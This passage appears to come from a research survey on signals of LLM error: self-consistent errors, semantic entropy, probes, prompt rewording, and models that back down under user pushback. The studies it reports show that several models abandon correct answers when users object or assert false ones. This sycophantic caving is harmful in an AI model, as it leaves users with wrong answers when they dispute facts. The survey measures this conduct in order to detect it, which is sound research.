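In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted self-consistent errors. They took the model's answer at a temperature of 0 and drew 15 more at 0.5. They classed a wrong first answer as a self-consistent error if all 16 answers meant the same thing, which they tested by checking whether the answers implied each other. Fewer samples or a lower temperature would make more errors look self-consistent, while misjudging a single paraphrase as different in meaning would remove an error from the count.

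In a comparison of nine Llama and Qwen models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. In a made-up example, a small model makes 100 errors and a large one makes 40, with 20 self-consistent errors each. Checking for agreement would then miss a fifth of the small model's errors and half of the large model's.

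Tan and colleagues then tested four kinds of detector on four models. The table gives the average AUROC across the models and both sets of questions. A probe is a classifier fitted to a model's activations, like Cacioli's. The probes here were trained on one set of questions and tested on the other.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.754 | 0.563 |
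| Probability of "True" | 0.788 | 0.664 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.463 |
| Probe | 0.886 | 0.749 |
| Probe plus a second model's probe | 0.922 | 0.828 |

The 0.463 follows almost directly from the definition. Tan and colleagues selected these wrong answers because the samples agreed, so a right answer ties with them if its samples also agree and ranks below them otherwise. The other rows are more informative. Even the probe, which has access to the model's activations, was much worse at separating right answers from self-consistent errors than from other errors.

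The AUROC for all errors is roughly the average of the two columns, weighted by how common each kind of error is. For semantic entropy, it would be about 0.78 if a quarter of the errors were self-consistent and 0.67 if half were. Agreement should therefore become a weaker signal as models improve. Farquhar and colleagues saw no such decline, with AUROCs between 0.78 and 0.81 for models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The effect may have been small over that range, or something else may have offset it.

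### Asking a second model

Different models often repeat different errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same error consistently. Tan and colleagues therefore fed each answer to a second model, trained a probe on that model's activations, and combined the two scores:

$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{own}} + \lambda\,s_{\text{second}}.$$

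They chose $\lambda$ using separate validation questions. In a test on self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B, the model's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.879, with $\lambda$ at 0.85. With Qwen2.5-72B, the best $\lambda$ was 1, so the original model's probe contributed nothing to the score. In these cases, the larger model may be able to answer more of the questions correctly. That can't fully explain the gains, since a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters still raised the AUROC to 0.845.

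Probes require access to a model's activations, which developers can't get from closed models. They can still compare the answers of two closed models, and Wang and Zhang cite evidence that even a weaker second model adds useful information. How much it adds depends on how often the two models share errors. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) recounts an audit by Kaihua Ding that found that confident errors recur across providers, so the 9.6% overlap between one pair of models may understate the overlap between others.

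### Reasoning makes errors more alike

Reasoning affects agreement too. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models on five benchmarks with their reasoning mode switched on and off, so the weights stayed the same. For each problem with at least two wrong answers among eight samples, Althoubi calculated the chance that two of the wrong answers, picked at random, coincide:

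$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of wrong answers and $n_a$ the number that give the particular wrong answer $a$. If six samples are wrong, four with 1493 and two with 1492, $C$ is (12 + 2)/30, or 0.47.

With reasoning, the models made fewer errors, but those errors were more likely to match. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%, while the average $C$ rose in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. The models get easier problems right when they reason, so the remaining errors are on harder problems, but $C$ rose almost as much on problems the models got wrong at least twice both with and without reasoning.

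Agreement was a slightly worse guide to errors when reasoning was turned on. On the four benchmarks other than MATH-500, its AUROC fell from 0.869 to 0.805 for the smaller model and from 0.893 to 0.830 for the larger one. When Althoubi compared different models instead of two modes of the same model, agreement was a very slightly better guide for the reasoning models, so the decline may not occur in other models.

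### Rewording the question

Sampling the same prompt again varies only the random draw. A system can instead vary the input, by asking "When did Spain and Portugal sign the Treaty of Tordesillas?" and then "The Treaty of Tordesillas dates from which year?" If the model answers 1494 all five times to one wording and 1493 all five times to the other, resampling either prompt alone would show perfect agreement and miss the disagreement between them.

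One method, SPUQ, compares the answer to the original question with the answers to several rewordings. It averages the similarities, giving more weight to rewordings closer to the original question. In Wang and Zhang's test, SPUQ used four rewordings and had an average AUROC of 0.776, between semantic entropy (0.761) and the best method that resampled a single prompt (0.783). Because SPUQ ran at a high temperature, an answer could change because of the new wording or random sampling. To separate these effects, a developer could keep the temperature near zero or draw several samples for each wording.

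Resampling can reveal epistemic uncertainty, because a model that lacks a fact may well give a different answer on each draw. Semantic entropy is meant to catch such errors. Wang and Zhang therefore make too sharp a division when they associate resampling mainly with aleatoric uncertainty and say that rewording adds information about epistemic uncertainty.

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested 16 models on multiple-choice questions without random sampling. They counted the option whose text was assigned the highest probability as the model's answer, so any change in the answer had to come from the prompt. They varied the prompt by shuffling the options or the worked examples, or by paraphrasing the text. They use "prompt multiplicity" to describe prompts that yield similar overall accuracy but different answers to individual questions.

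Llama 2 13B Chat scored about 35% on the Med-HALT medical questions with every version of the prompt, with a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point. Yet it gave different answers to at least two versions for 60.5% of the questions. Llama 3 8B Instruct had almost the same accuracy, but its answer changed on only 31% of the questions. The share of questions with changed answers can grow but never shrink as more versions are added, because a single different answer is enough to count a question as changed. Ganesh and colleagues therefore also calculated the chance that two randomly chosen versions give the same answer, and called a question prompt-agnostic if that chance was at least 0.8.

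Rewording the prompt exposes only some errors. Most errors on Med-HALT changed with the prompt, but most errors on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, did not. In one Med-HALT case, about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, Llama 3 8B changed its answer when the options were reordered. The Instruct version kept choosing tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy, so neither resampling nor shuffling the options would have flagged that answer.

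Even a right answer may be a guess. Ganesh and colleagues class right answers that depend on the prompt as randomness, along with the wrong ones. Gemma 3 12B got 38.6% of the questions right on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with four options. Althoubi estimates that 53% of those right answers were lucky guesses, assuming the model knew some answers and guessed evenly on the rest. Under that assumption, no signal drawn from its output could distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones, which caps the AUROC at 0.735. Agreement across samples reached 0.605.

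Ganesh and colleagues conclude that existing detectors detect consistency rather than correctness. They compared average scores from four detectors across the 16 models on three benchmarks. The scores differed significantly between prompt-agnostic and prompt-sensitive answers in 11 of the 12 tests, and between right and wrong answers in 6. The six nonsignificant results for correctness don't prove that the scores are unrelated to it, because averaging over each model discards much of the information, as the paper acknowledges. The conclusion fits TruthfulQA best, where none of the four detectors' scores differed significantly between right and wrong answers.

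An entropy of zero therefore shows that the model's output is stable under the test conditions, but not that the answer is correct or that the model would keep it when challenged. According to Althoubi's summary of Ding's audit, GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA-Diamond questions where its agreement exceeded 0.8. The exact figure is uncertain because the data came from students' separate runs, with no record of the model version. Ding also found that reordering the options cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 0.50 to 0.29, so some of the agreement came from an option's position rather than its content.

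A more consistent model is not necessarily safer. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) measured how consistently models applied medical concepts across related prompts and compared this with their vulnerability to known medical mistakes. Among models with similar medical knowledge, the more consistent ones were more vulnerable. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict where it would make mistakes.

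## When a model backs down under pushback, was its answer wrong?

If a model answers 1493 in all five samples, the samples show no sign of uncertainty, but the model might still change its answer when a user objects. Backing down is a sign of error only if the model changes wrong answers more often than right ones.

### Kinds of challenge and ways to score them

Challenges differ in how much apparent evidence they contain. These are possible objections to the answer "1494".

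| Kind of challenge | Example |
|---|---|
| Bare doubt | "Are you sure?" |
| Flat contradiction | "You are wrong!" |
| Claimed expertise | "I have a doctorate in Iberian history, and I don't think so." |
| Reasoned counterargument | "The pope divided the new lands in 1493, so the treaty must date from that year." |

Some benchmarks combine several kinds of pushback. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) audits one of these, SycEval, which starts with a bare objection and adds, in turn, a claim of expertise, a made-up justification and a made-up citation.

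The simplest score records whether the model kept or changed its answer. Another counts how many rounds of pushback the model goes through before changing it. *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) used four rounds, in which the user contradicts the model, confidently asserts a false answer, insists on it, and finally appeals to an authority. Four rounds allow five scores instead of two, but many answers can still get the same score. Llama 3.2 3B adopted the false answer by the fourth round on 95.8% of the questions it had first answered correctly in two wordings, compared with 55.4% for Qwen 3.5 9B.

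A third kind of score compares the answer's probability before and after the challenge. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) uses the change in log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln(p/(1-p))$. A rise from 50% to 60% is a change of 0.41, while a rise from 98% to 99% is a change of 0.70, because it halves the remaining chance of error.

### An idealised model of a flip

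Bayes' rule gives a simple account of what a flip could mean. It is an idealisation, and real models depart from it in several ways. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives its answer before the challenge, and let $w$ be the weight of the challenge:

$$L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad w = \ln\frac{P(\text{challenge} \mid \text{answer wrong})}{P(\text{challenge} \mid \text{answer right})}, \qquad L_{\text{after}} = L - w.$$

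If there are only two possible answers, the model flips when $L < w$.

Suppose the model gives 1494 a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1, and treats "Are you sure?" as three times as likely after a wrong answer as after a right one. The odds fall to 4 to 3, a probability of 0.57, and the model keeps its answer. If it treats a flat contradiction as nine times as likely after a wrong answer, the odds fall from 4 to 1 to 4 to 9, a probability of 0.31, and the model changes its answer.

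One challenge therefore yields one bit of information. With the factor of three, the model keeps every answer above 0.75 and changes every answer below it, so answers at 0.76 and 0.99 get the same score. Challenges of different strengths could distinguish them, which is why some estimators combine several.

Flips also rank answers correctly only if the objection carries the same weight for every question. Suppose the model gives a right answer to one question a probability of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) and a wrong answer to another 0.6 (odds of 1.5 to 1). If the objection divides the odds by 12 on the first question and by 1.2 on the second, the model abandons the right answer and keeps the wrong one.

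The challenge lowers the log-odds by $w$ whatever the starting probability $p$, so the size of the drop measures how much the challenge counts, not how sure the model was. The log-odds left after the challenge would be a better guide to error. An observer who already knows $p$ learns nothing more from a flip, so pushback is useful only if $p$ is unavailable or unreliable, or if the challenge leads the model to do new work, such as repeating a calculation.

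In many of the experiments below, the software sends the same objection whether the answer is right or wrong, so the objection is not evidence of an error and should get zero weight. Nothing in the model's input indicates this, so $w$ reflects how the model has learned to treat objections in general.

### How well the idealisation fits

The closest test comes from Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two numbers was a city's latitude, and measured its confidence by the token probabilities of the two options, rescaled to match its accuracy. They then hid its answer, told it that another model, whose accuracy they stated, had chosen the other option, and asked again.

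The flip rate fell sharply once confidence passed a threshold, much as the idealisation predicts. The threshold rose with the adviser's stated accuracy. The last two columns give the thresholds and stated accuracies as log-odds.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence at which half the answers flip | Implied weight | Correct weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.77 | 1.21 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.92 | 2.44 | 0.41 |
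| 70% | 0.96 | 3.18 | 0.85 |

With two options, an adviser who is right 50% of the time is no better than a coin toss, but Gemma usually switched to that adviser's answer unless its own confidence was above 77%. Across all stated adviser accuracies, opposing advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, while supporting advice moved it 1.10 times as far.

More recent models also give more weight to sources that seem reliable. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 false answers to questions they had got right. The models adopted the false answer more often when the prompt gave its source a better track record. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer chose the source's answer more often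 than the user's. Telling the models that only a private grader, not the user, would see the reply made little difference. This suggests that much of what looks like an attempt to please the user is a tendency to treat any claim in the conversation as evidence.

How much weight to give a surviving answer or a flip varies greatly between models, however. On a set of questions where the suggestion was right half the time, Opus 5 adopted it in 21% of cases when it came from the user and 27% when it came from a credible source. Sonnet 5 adopted it in 78% and 98%. In the idealisation, Opus 5 has a low threshold for keeping its answer, so even a weakly held answer survives. An answer that survives pushback is therefore less reassuring from Opus 5 than from Sonnet 5, and a flip is a stronger warning.

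*BASIL* finds that a model can also give a belief extra weight simply because it is the user's. Atwell and colleagues compared prompts that attributed a belief to a named third party with prompts that stated the same belief in the first person. The first-person version raised the log-odds by 0.624 more than the third-party version in Llama 3.2 3B, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 65%, but by only 0.069 more in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.075 more in GPT-4o mini.

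They also asked each model for the probabilities that go into Bayes' rule, and compared the calculated result with the probability the model stated after seeing the evidence. The typical gap was already about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the prompt contained no opinion. Adding a user's opinion tended to widen the gap if the model had already adjusted its probability too much in response to the evidence, and to close it by accident if the model had adjusted too little. These tests concern moral judgments, social norms and the outcomes of conversations, and the opinion comes with the question instead of after an answer. So they are evidence about how models update, and only indirect evidence about flips.

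There is also evidence that low confidence only partly explains flips. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, found that Qwen3-4B abandoned 11.3% of the right answers it had given at least 90% probability, not far below the 13.6% for all its right answers. Lower confidence did make the model more likely to back down, but another factor must also differ between questions, and an obvious candidate is how strong the challenge was.

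### Flip rates on right and wrong answers

Two numbers are enough to show how well a flip separates right from wrong answers. Let $f_R$ be the flip rate on right answers and $f_W$ the flip rate on wrong ones, and score an answer 1 if it holds and 0 if it flips. A random right answer beats a random wrong one when the right one holds and the wrong one flips, which has probability $(1-f_R)f_W$. They tie when both hold or both flip, and ties count half:

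$$\text{AUROC} = (1-f_R)f_W + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(1-f_R)(1-f_W) + f_R f_W\bigr] = \frac{1 + f_W - f_R}{2}.$$

The score depends only on the difference between the two flip rates. A model that flips on 10% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones scores 0.60, and so does one that flips on 60% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) published the first large set of such rates in *Are You Sure?*. In their FlipFlop experiment, they challenged ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on seven classification tasks. The models flipped 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by 17%. The table gives the average flip rates for each challenge and the AUROC they imply.

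| Challenge | Right answers that flip | Wrong answers that flip | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you absolutely certain about that?" | 21.4% | 30.6% | 0.55 |
| "Are you sure?" | 24.8% | 36.4% | 0.56 |
| User claims a doctorate | 43.9% | 57.8% | 0.57 |
| User's teacher called the answer wrong | 52.2% | 64.2% | 0.56 |
| "I don't think so, are you sure?" | 54.4% | 68.9% | 0.57 |

More strongly worded pushback more than doubled how often models abandoned right answers, but it barely changed how well backing down predicted an error. All ten models backed down more often when their first answer was wrong, but the difference was small, with AUROCs from 0.51 for PaLM 2 Bison to 0.62 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4 backed down far less often than GPT-3.5 Turbo, but its AUROC was no higher, at 0.60.

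For newer models, published results often omit flips from one wrong answer to another. Without them, the cave rate $k$ is still the full flip rate on right answers, but the flip rate on wrong answers, $f_W$, can be anywhere from the correction rate $c$ to 1. The AUROC is therefore between $(1+c-k)/2$ and $(2-k)/2$.

The Certainty Robustness Benchmark, by Saadat and Nemzer, gives counts for four models. Only GPT-5.2 collapsed under pushback, and only when the wording was "Are you sure?"

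| Model | "Are you sure?": cave / correction rate | AUROC at least | "You are wrong!": cave / correction rate | AUROC at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% / 23% | 0.61 | 8% / 35% | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% / 14% | 0.54 | 71% / 16% | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% / 9% | 0.27 | 23% / 16% | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8% / 9% | 0.51 | 19% / 14% | 0.47 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept most of its right answers when the challenge only expressed doubt, but abandoned most of them when told "You are wrong!" GPT-5.2 did the opposite. Even if Sonnet had also abandoned every wrong answer when told it was wrong, using its flips to detect wrong answers would give an AUROC of only 0.65. Gemini 3 Pro has the best minimum for both challenges, but its correction rates are rough estimates because it gave only 31 wrong answers.

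Questions with two possible answers avoid the missing category. Huang and Zhang asked models to track two counters through a short program and say whether one of them ended above a threshold. When the user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up its wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than its right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up its right answers more often, by 17 points. By the formula above, these differences give AUROCs of roughly 0.76 and 0.42.

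The replies suggest that this is because Sonnet changed its answers after checking them, while Haiku changed its answers out of deference. Without a challenge, 15% of Sonnet's replies showed new calculations. Under most of the politely worded challenges, this rose to between 70% and 91%, and the great majority of the replies with calculations ended on the correct answer. Haiku mostly changed its answer without showing any new work.

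### Room to reason, and the break-even rule

If flips are informative because the model checks its answer, the model needs space to check. Lee tested this on four open models with up to 8 billion parameters. The user always objected, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the model could write up to a fixed number of tokens before giving its final answer. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on 1,000 questions each from MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and ARC-Challenge (school science questions).

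| Questions | Reply limit (tokens) | First accuracy | Cave rate | Correction rate | Change in accuracy (points) | AUROC at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 96 | 65.8% | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 | 0.52 |
| MMLU | 1,024 | 66.0% | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 | 0.65 |
| ARC | 96 | 85.9% | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 | 0.59 |
| ARC | 1,024 | 85.9% | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 | 0.73 |

Longer replies mainly raised the correction rate, which more than doubled on ARC while the cave rate stayed the same. An evaluation that cuts replies short would therefore miss most of the corrections and make pushback look purely harmful.

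The pushback may contribute little to this effect. Lee reads the first answer from the probabilities of the option letters, so the model cannot reason until after the challenge. Lee does not include a run in which the model writes 1,024 tokens with no objection, which would show how many corrections come from reasoning alone. A model that reasoned before its first answer might correct far fewer errors when challenged.

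Lee also gives a rule for when accepting the second answer raises accuracy. If the first accuracy is $a$, the model gains $(1-a)c$ from corrections and loses $ak$ to caves, so the change is

$$\Delta = (1-a)c - ak,$$

which is positive when $a$ is below $c/(c+k)$. For Qwen3-4B on ARC with full replies, the break-even point is 0.496/(0.496 + 0.036), or 93.2%. Its accuracy of 85.9% is below that, so pushback helps. Another model, OLMo-2 7B, has a break-even point of 74.2% on ARC and a first accuracy of 76.6%, and its estimated accuracy fell by 1.2 points, though the change was within the margin of error.

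The rule is about whether to trust the second answer, not whether a flip casts doubt on the first. OLMo's AUROC on ARC is at least 0.62, even though accepting its revised answers would probably have lowered accuracy. A system could discard the second answer and still use the flip as a reason to escalate.

Making a model more resistant to pushback does not necessarily improve the signal. Lee added a fixed vector to Qwen3-4B's activations to discourage flips, in a test where the model answered the challenge without reasoning. The cave rate fell from 6.1% to zero, but the correction rate also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%. Shapira and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they used system prompts to discourage sycophancy. The models that became less likely to adopt a user's claim also became less likely to adopt one from a reliable source.

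### A filter on 1,000 science questions

On ARC with full replies, Qwen3-4B first gets 859 of the 1,000 questions right and 141 wrong. Applying the cave and correction rates to these counts gives the following split, which shows what a flip means for a system acting on it.

| First answer | Holds | Flips |
|---|---|---|
| Right (859) | 828 | 31 |
| Wrong (141) | at most 71 | at least 70 |

If the system keeps the answers that the model maintains under pushback and sends the rest to a person, that person has to review at least 101 questions. The model's first answer is wrong on at least 70 of those, or 69%. At most 71 of the other 899 answers are wrong, so the error rate falls from 14.1% to 7.9% or less while the system still answers about 90% of the questions itself. Sending 101 randomly chosen questions to a person would leave the error rate at about 14.1%.

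The bounds are needed because Lee does not report how many of the 71 other wrong answers changed to a different wrong option. If 20 did, the system would escalate 121 questions, of which the model had answered 74% wrong, and the error rate on the rest would be 5.8%. If all 71 did, the system would escalate every wrong answer and still answer 83% of the questions, all correctly. Without a human reviewer, the system could accept the second answer every time and get 898 of the 1,000 questions right.

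By the same calculation, discarding answers that flip works less well on MMLU. At least 62% of the flips were away from a wrong first answer, and the error rate falls from 34% to 25% or less. When GPT-5.2 was asked "Are you sure?", it abandoned more right answers than it had wrong answers in total, so most of its flips were away from right answers.

How often a flip means the original answer was wrong depends on the model's accuracy as well as its flip rates. Suppose a better model got 990 of the 1,000 ARC questions right but had Qwen3-4B's cave and correction rates. It would abandon about 36 right answers and correct only 5 wrong ones. Even if the other 5 wrong answers changed to different wrong answers, about four-fifths of the flips would be away from right answers. The AUROC would still be at least 0.73 because it does not depend on how common errors are.

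### What else can make an answer change

The wording of a challenge affects models differently. Huang and Zhang compared users who state the opposite view with users who only dispute the answer, on moral questions with no answer key. Beyond the flips that occur without a challenge, a fairly confident opposing opinion raised GPT-5 mini's flip rate by 38 points and a mild dispute raised it by 5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the opinion added 13 points and the dispute added 22. Across ten models, the average rank correlation between the two kinds of challenge was −0.01, so a model's resistance to one barely predicts its resistance to the other. Within a single model, flips were much more common on questions where its samples disagreed.

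Naming an alternative answer adds weight to a challenge. Gupta and colleagues added "I think the answer is [X]" to an objection and left the rest unchanged. In five tests on small open models, this raised the share of replies that matched the user's claim by 14 to 49 percentage points. If a developer names an alternative for only some questions, some challenges are stronger than others, and flips are no longer a fair way to rank the answers.

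Even formatting instructions can affect how often a model backs down. When Gupta and colleagues moved the instruction to reply with only a letter out of the objection and into the original question, the cave rate rose by 19 points for Qwen2.5-3B and fell by 8 for Qwen3-4B. The instruction's wording also changed slightly, so position may not be the only cause.

Software also has to distinguish a changed answer from a polite phrase. In Lee's tests, OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its replies to MMLU challenges with a concession such as "You're right", but abandoned only about 20% of its right answers. A changed answer also doesn't always last. In tests by Dutta and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B adopted the false answer on 62 of 67 questions, then gave the right answer to all 62 when asked again in the same conversation. Llama 3.2 3B recovered in only 8% of such cases.

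Some answers would change without any challenge. In Huang and Zhang's control, which deleted the objection, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 26% of its answers on some of the hardest arithmetic problems. If it changed 40% under a challenge, only 14 percentage points would be due to the objection. The other 26 points may still help find errors, because an answer that changes without an objection could be a guess, but repeated sampling would reveal that too.

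A single run can also hide a tendency to back down. If a model would back down in 20% of replays, its most likely reply is still to keep its answer, so at a temperature of zero it appears never to back down. Gupta and colleagues therefore drew 20 replies to each challenge. This turns a yes-or-no result into a graded score but multiplies the number of calls.

Whether the model can see its own earlier answer has a particularly large effect on how often it changes that answer. In the latitude experiment, opposing advice changed 85% of Gemma's answers when they were hidden from the transcript and 39% when they were visible. With no advice, Gemma never changed a visible answer but changed about one in eight hidden ones. The model does not simply copy the answer it sees, because when Kumaran and colleagues replaced its right answers with wrong ones on a trivial task of picking the even number,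 it changed 74.5% of them.

The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a similar bias in six open-weight models, which were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. When a user pushes back in the same chat, the model is therefore already biased toward keeping its answer. A developer could remove that bias by presenting the answer as someone else's, but the model might then abandon more right answers too. The latitude comparison pools right and wrong first answers, so it does not show which approach exposes errors better.

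The text around an earlier answer can also affect whether a model keeps it. When challenged, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned right answers less often if the transcript included a full derivation than if it gave only the result (Huang and Zhang). This benefit did not clearly reappear on new problems, so it may depend on the task. When the challenge disputed the answer, a derivation with a planted mistake also made the model less likely to abandon the resulting wrong answer.

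Finally, a good argument can make a model abandon a right answer that it would keep if the user merely expressed doubt. In *Who Flips?*, seven models wrote arguments for wrong options on MMLU questions. After answering a question correctly, each model saw one of its own arguments without being told who had written it. Qwen3.5-35B abandoned 17.5% of its right answers and Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 97.3%. Telling the models that the argument was their own earlier reasoning raised the flip rate by another 7 percentage points on average, so models' preference for their own words can also lead them away from a right answer.

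Averaged over models, right answers flipped 21% of the time in elementary mathematics and 81% of the time in moral disputes. The models may have been less sure of the moral answers, or the wrong options may have been easier to defend. A flip looks the same in both cases, but it would be a sign of uncertainty only in the first.

The experiment challenged only right answers, so it shows how often models abandon those but not how often they abandon wrong ones. The first rate still limits how well backing down can identify wrong answers. When the researchers used the argument that had flipped the most models on each question, Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 99.9% of its right answers. Its AUROC under those arguments can't exceed 0.50, even if it also abandons every wrong answer. GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.6% of its right answers, so its AUROC could reach 0.88, but only if it also abandons nearly all its wrong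 ones.

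## How closely does resistance to pushback track the other two signals?

Experiments find a loose link between resistance to pushback and the other two signals in most language models. Answers that vary across samples flip more often, but many answers that flip looked certain beforehand. The idealised model of a flip would imply a close link if every objection carried the same weight.

### Flip rates with and without agreement

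Guo and colleagues built the MUSE evaluation to measure how answer flips depend on agreement across samples. They used multiple-choice questions from medicine, economics and business, and drew 100 samples per question from six open models at a temperature of 1. For GPT-5.4, they drew 50 samples on 300 questions per dataset. Each model then chose between the right answer and three random wrong ones. Next, the user asked the model to decide between its first answer and a fifth option, which was also wrong.

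The table gives the percentage of answers that flipped, first where all the samples agreed (zero entropy) and then where they did not. The last column, calculated from the published rates, gives the approximate share of flips in economics that came from questions with zero entropy.

| Model | Economics: agree | Economics: disagree | Diagnosis: agree | Diagnosis: disagree | Economics flips from "agree" |
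|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 13.5 | 40.9 | 37.1 | 50.5 | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.8 | 29.1 | 39.9 | 53.2 | 92% |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 7.4 | 21.4 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 83% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 20.0 | 60.6 | 48.9 | 67.2 | 82% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 5.6 | 12.4 | 10.4 | 14.8 | 49% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.0 | 77.2 | 24.9 | 48.2 | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.5 | 21.9 | 16.6 | 18.1 | 70% |
| Average | 10.1 | 37.6 | 29.0 | 39.6 | |

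In economics, the average flip rate was nearly four times as high when samples disagreed as when they agreed, but in diagnosis it was only about a third higher. The other two datasets fell in between, with the average rising from 24.5% to 35.1% in medical treatment and from 16.2% to 29.9% in business. For some models, agreement barely indicated which answers they would keep when challenged. Granite flipped equally often in diagnosis whether or not its samples agreed, and Olmo's rates were nearly the same in treatment (10.9% and 11.0%) and business (4.9% and 4.6%).

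Even when a model flips much more often on questions where its samples disagree, most of its flips can occur on questions where they agree. Llama's samples disagreed on only about 4% of the economics questions, roughly 35 of 844. It flipped on most of those, but they account for only about a third of its flips. Using disagreement to predict which of Llama's answers would flip, rather than which were wrong, gives an AUROC of about 0.66, and no other combination of model and dataset in the study does noticeably better.

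Huang and Zhang found a similar pattern on moral questions, after subtracting the flips that happened without a challenge. They drew 21 answers to each of 240 questions. When at least four of the 21 answers differed from the majority, an opposing opinion flipped the models' answers about 40 percentage points more often than when all 21 agreed. For Claude Sonnet 5, an opposing opinion raised the flip rate by 92 points on the ten most evenly split questions and by 17.5 points on the unanimous ones. But there were so many unanimous questions that they accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models that opinions moved most. For example, Sonnet 5 said all 21 times that it was acceptable to clean an open wound by pouring water on it, then called it wrong when the user disagreed. Opposing opinions did not move Claude Opus 5, even on questions where its samples disagreed.

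The effect of an opinion also depends on the task. On arithmetic problems that split the models' first answers, the same opinion had an effect 61 points smaller for GPT-5 mini and 65 points smaller for Gemini 3.5 Flash than on evenly split moral questions. So a flip rate measured on one kind of question may be far off for another kind, even at the same level of agreement.

Pushback and sampling overlap most when the model is challenged on an answer it seldom gives. Huang and Zhang put a minority answer from the model's own samples into the transcript and then challenged it. Nine of ten models returned to their usual answer more often, by 32 to 77 points, almost regardless of the content of the user's message. Such a flip shows that the displayed answer was unusual for the model, which a few more samples would also have shown.

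### Yielding when every sample agrees

A model can give the same wrong answer in every sample, so it can have good reason to reconsider even a unanimous answer. If only 80% of a model's unanimous answers are right, for example, some willingness to change them is reasonable. Guo and colleagues therefore go too far when they call a flip at zero entropy "pure sycophancy" on the grounds that the model was absolutely certain.

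In the main experiment, the user sent a neutral message that asked the model to consider an alternative option, re-evaluate the question and make a final decision. In a separate test, the user endorsed the option or attributed it to an attending physician or a panel of senior economists. On the economics questions, this raised the flip rate at zero entropy for Mistral and Qwen, while GPT-5.4 became more likely to flip only where it was uncertain. The increase in the flip rate at zero entropy over the neutral message is a better estimate of deference than the full rate.

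*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tested six open models with up to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. After a model had answered correctly, Hu and Qu inserted six lines that each asserted the same wrong answer ("The answer is B") without naming a source. The models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers, compared with 10.3% when merely asked to double-check and 79.4% when the lines came from a panel of expert professors. Most of these changes therefore required only the repeated text. In a smaller test on two of the models, labelling the text an unrelated random string cut the flip rate from 97% to 52%, which suggests that the models were treating the bare assertion as evidence.

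The flip rate also depends on which wrong answer is suggested. When Guo and colleagues suggested the wrong option that the model had picked most often in sampling, flips became more common even at zero entropy. They report entropies separately for each set of options, which suggests that the entropy covers only the four options first offered. If so, a model could have been uncertain about the fifth option without raising the entropy.

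Chance agreement between draws explains little of the yielding in MUSE, though it may explain more in the moral experiment. Huang and Zhang point out that 21 matching draws are still compatible with a 13% probability of giving the other answer. For 100 matching draws, the same calculation gives 3%. In the latitude experiment, opposing advice could overturn answers that Gemma held with about 90% confidence. An answer with a probability of 0.9 would come out the same in all 21 draws about 11% of the time, but almost never in all 100. Some answers that were unanimous across 21 draws may therefore have been weak enough for opposing advice to overturn.

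MUSE does not test whether yielding predicts error. Guo and colleagues pool right and wrong first answers, so the 37.6% flip rate could come mainly from either group. Because the fifth option is always wrong, no flip in the experiment can correct a mistake.

### Testing a repeated answer with related questions

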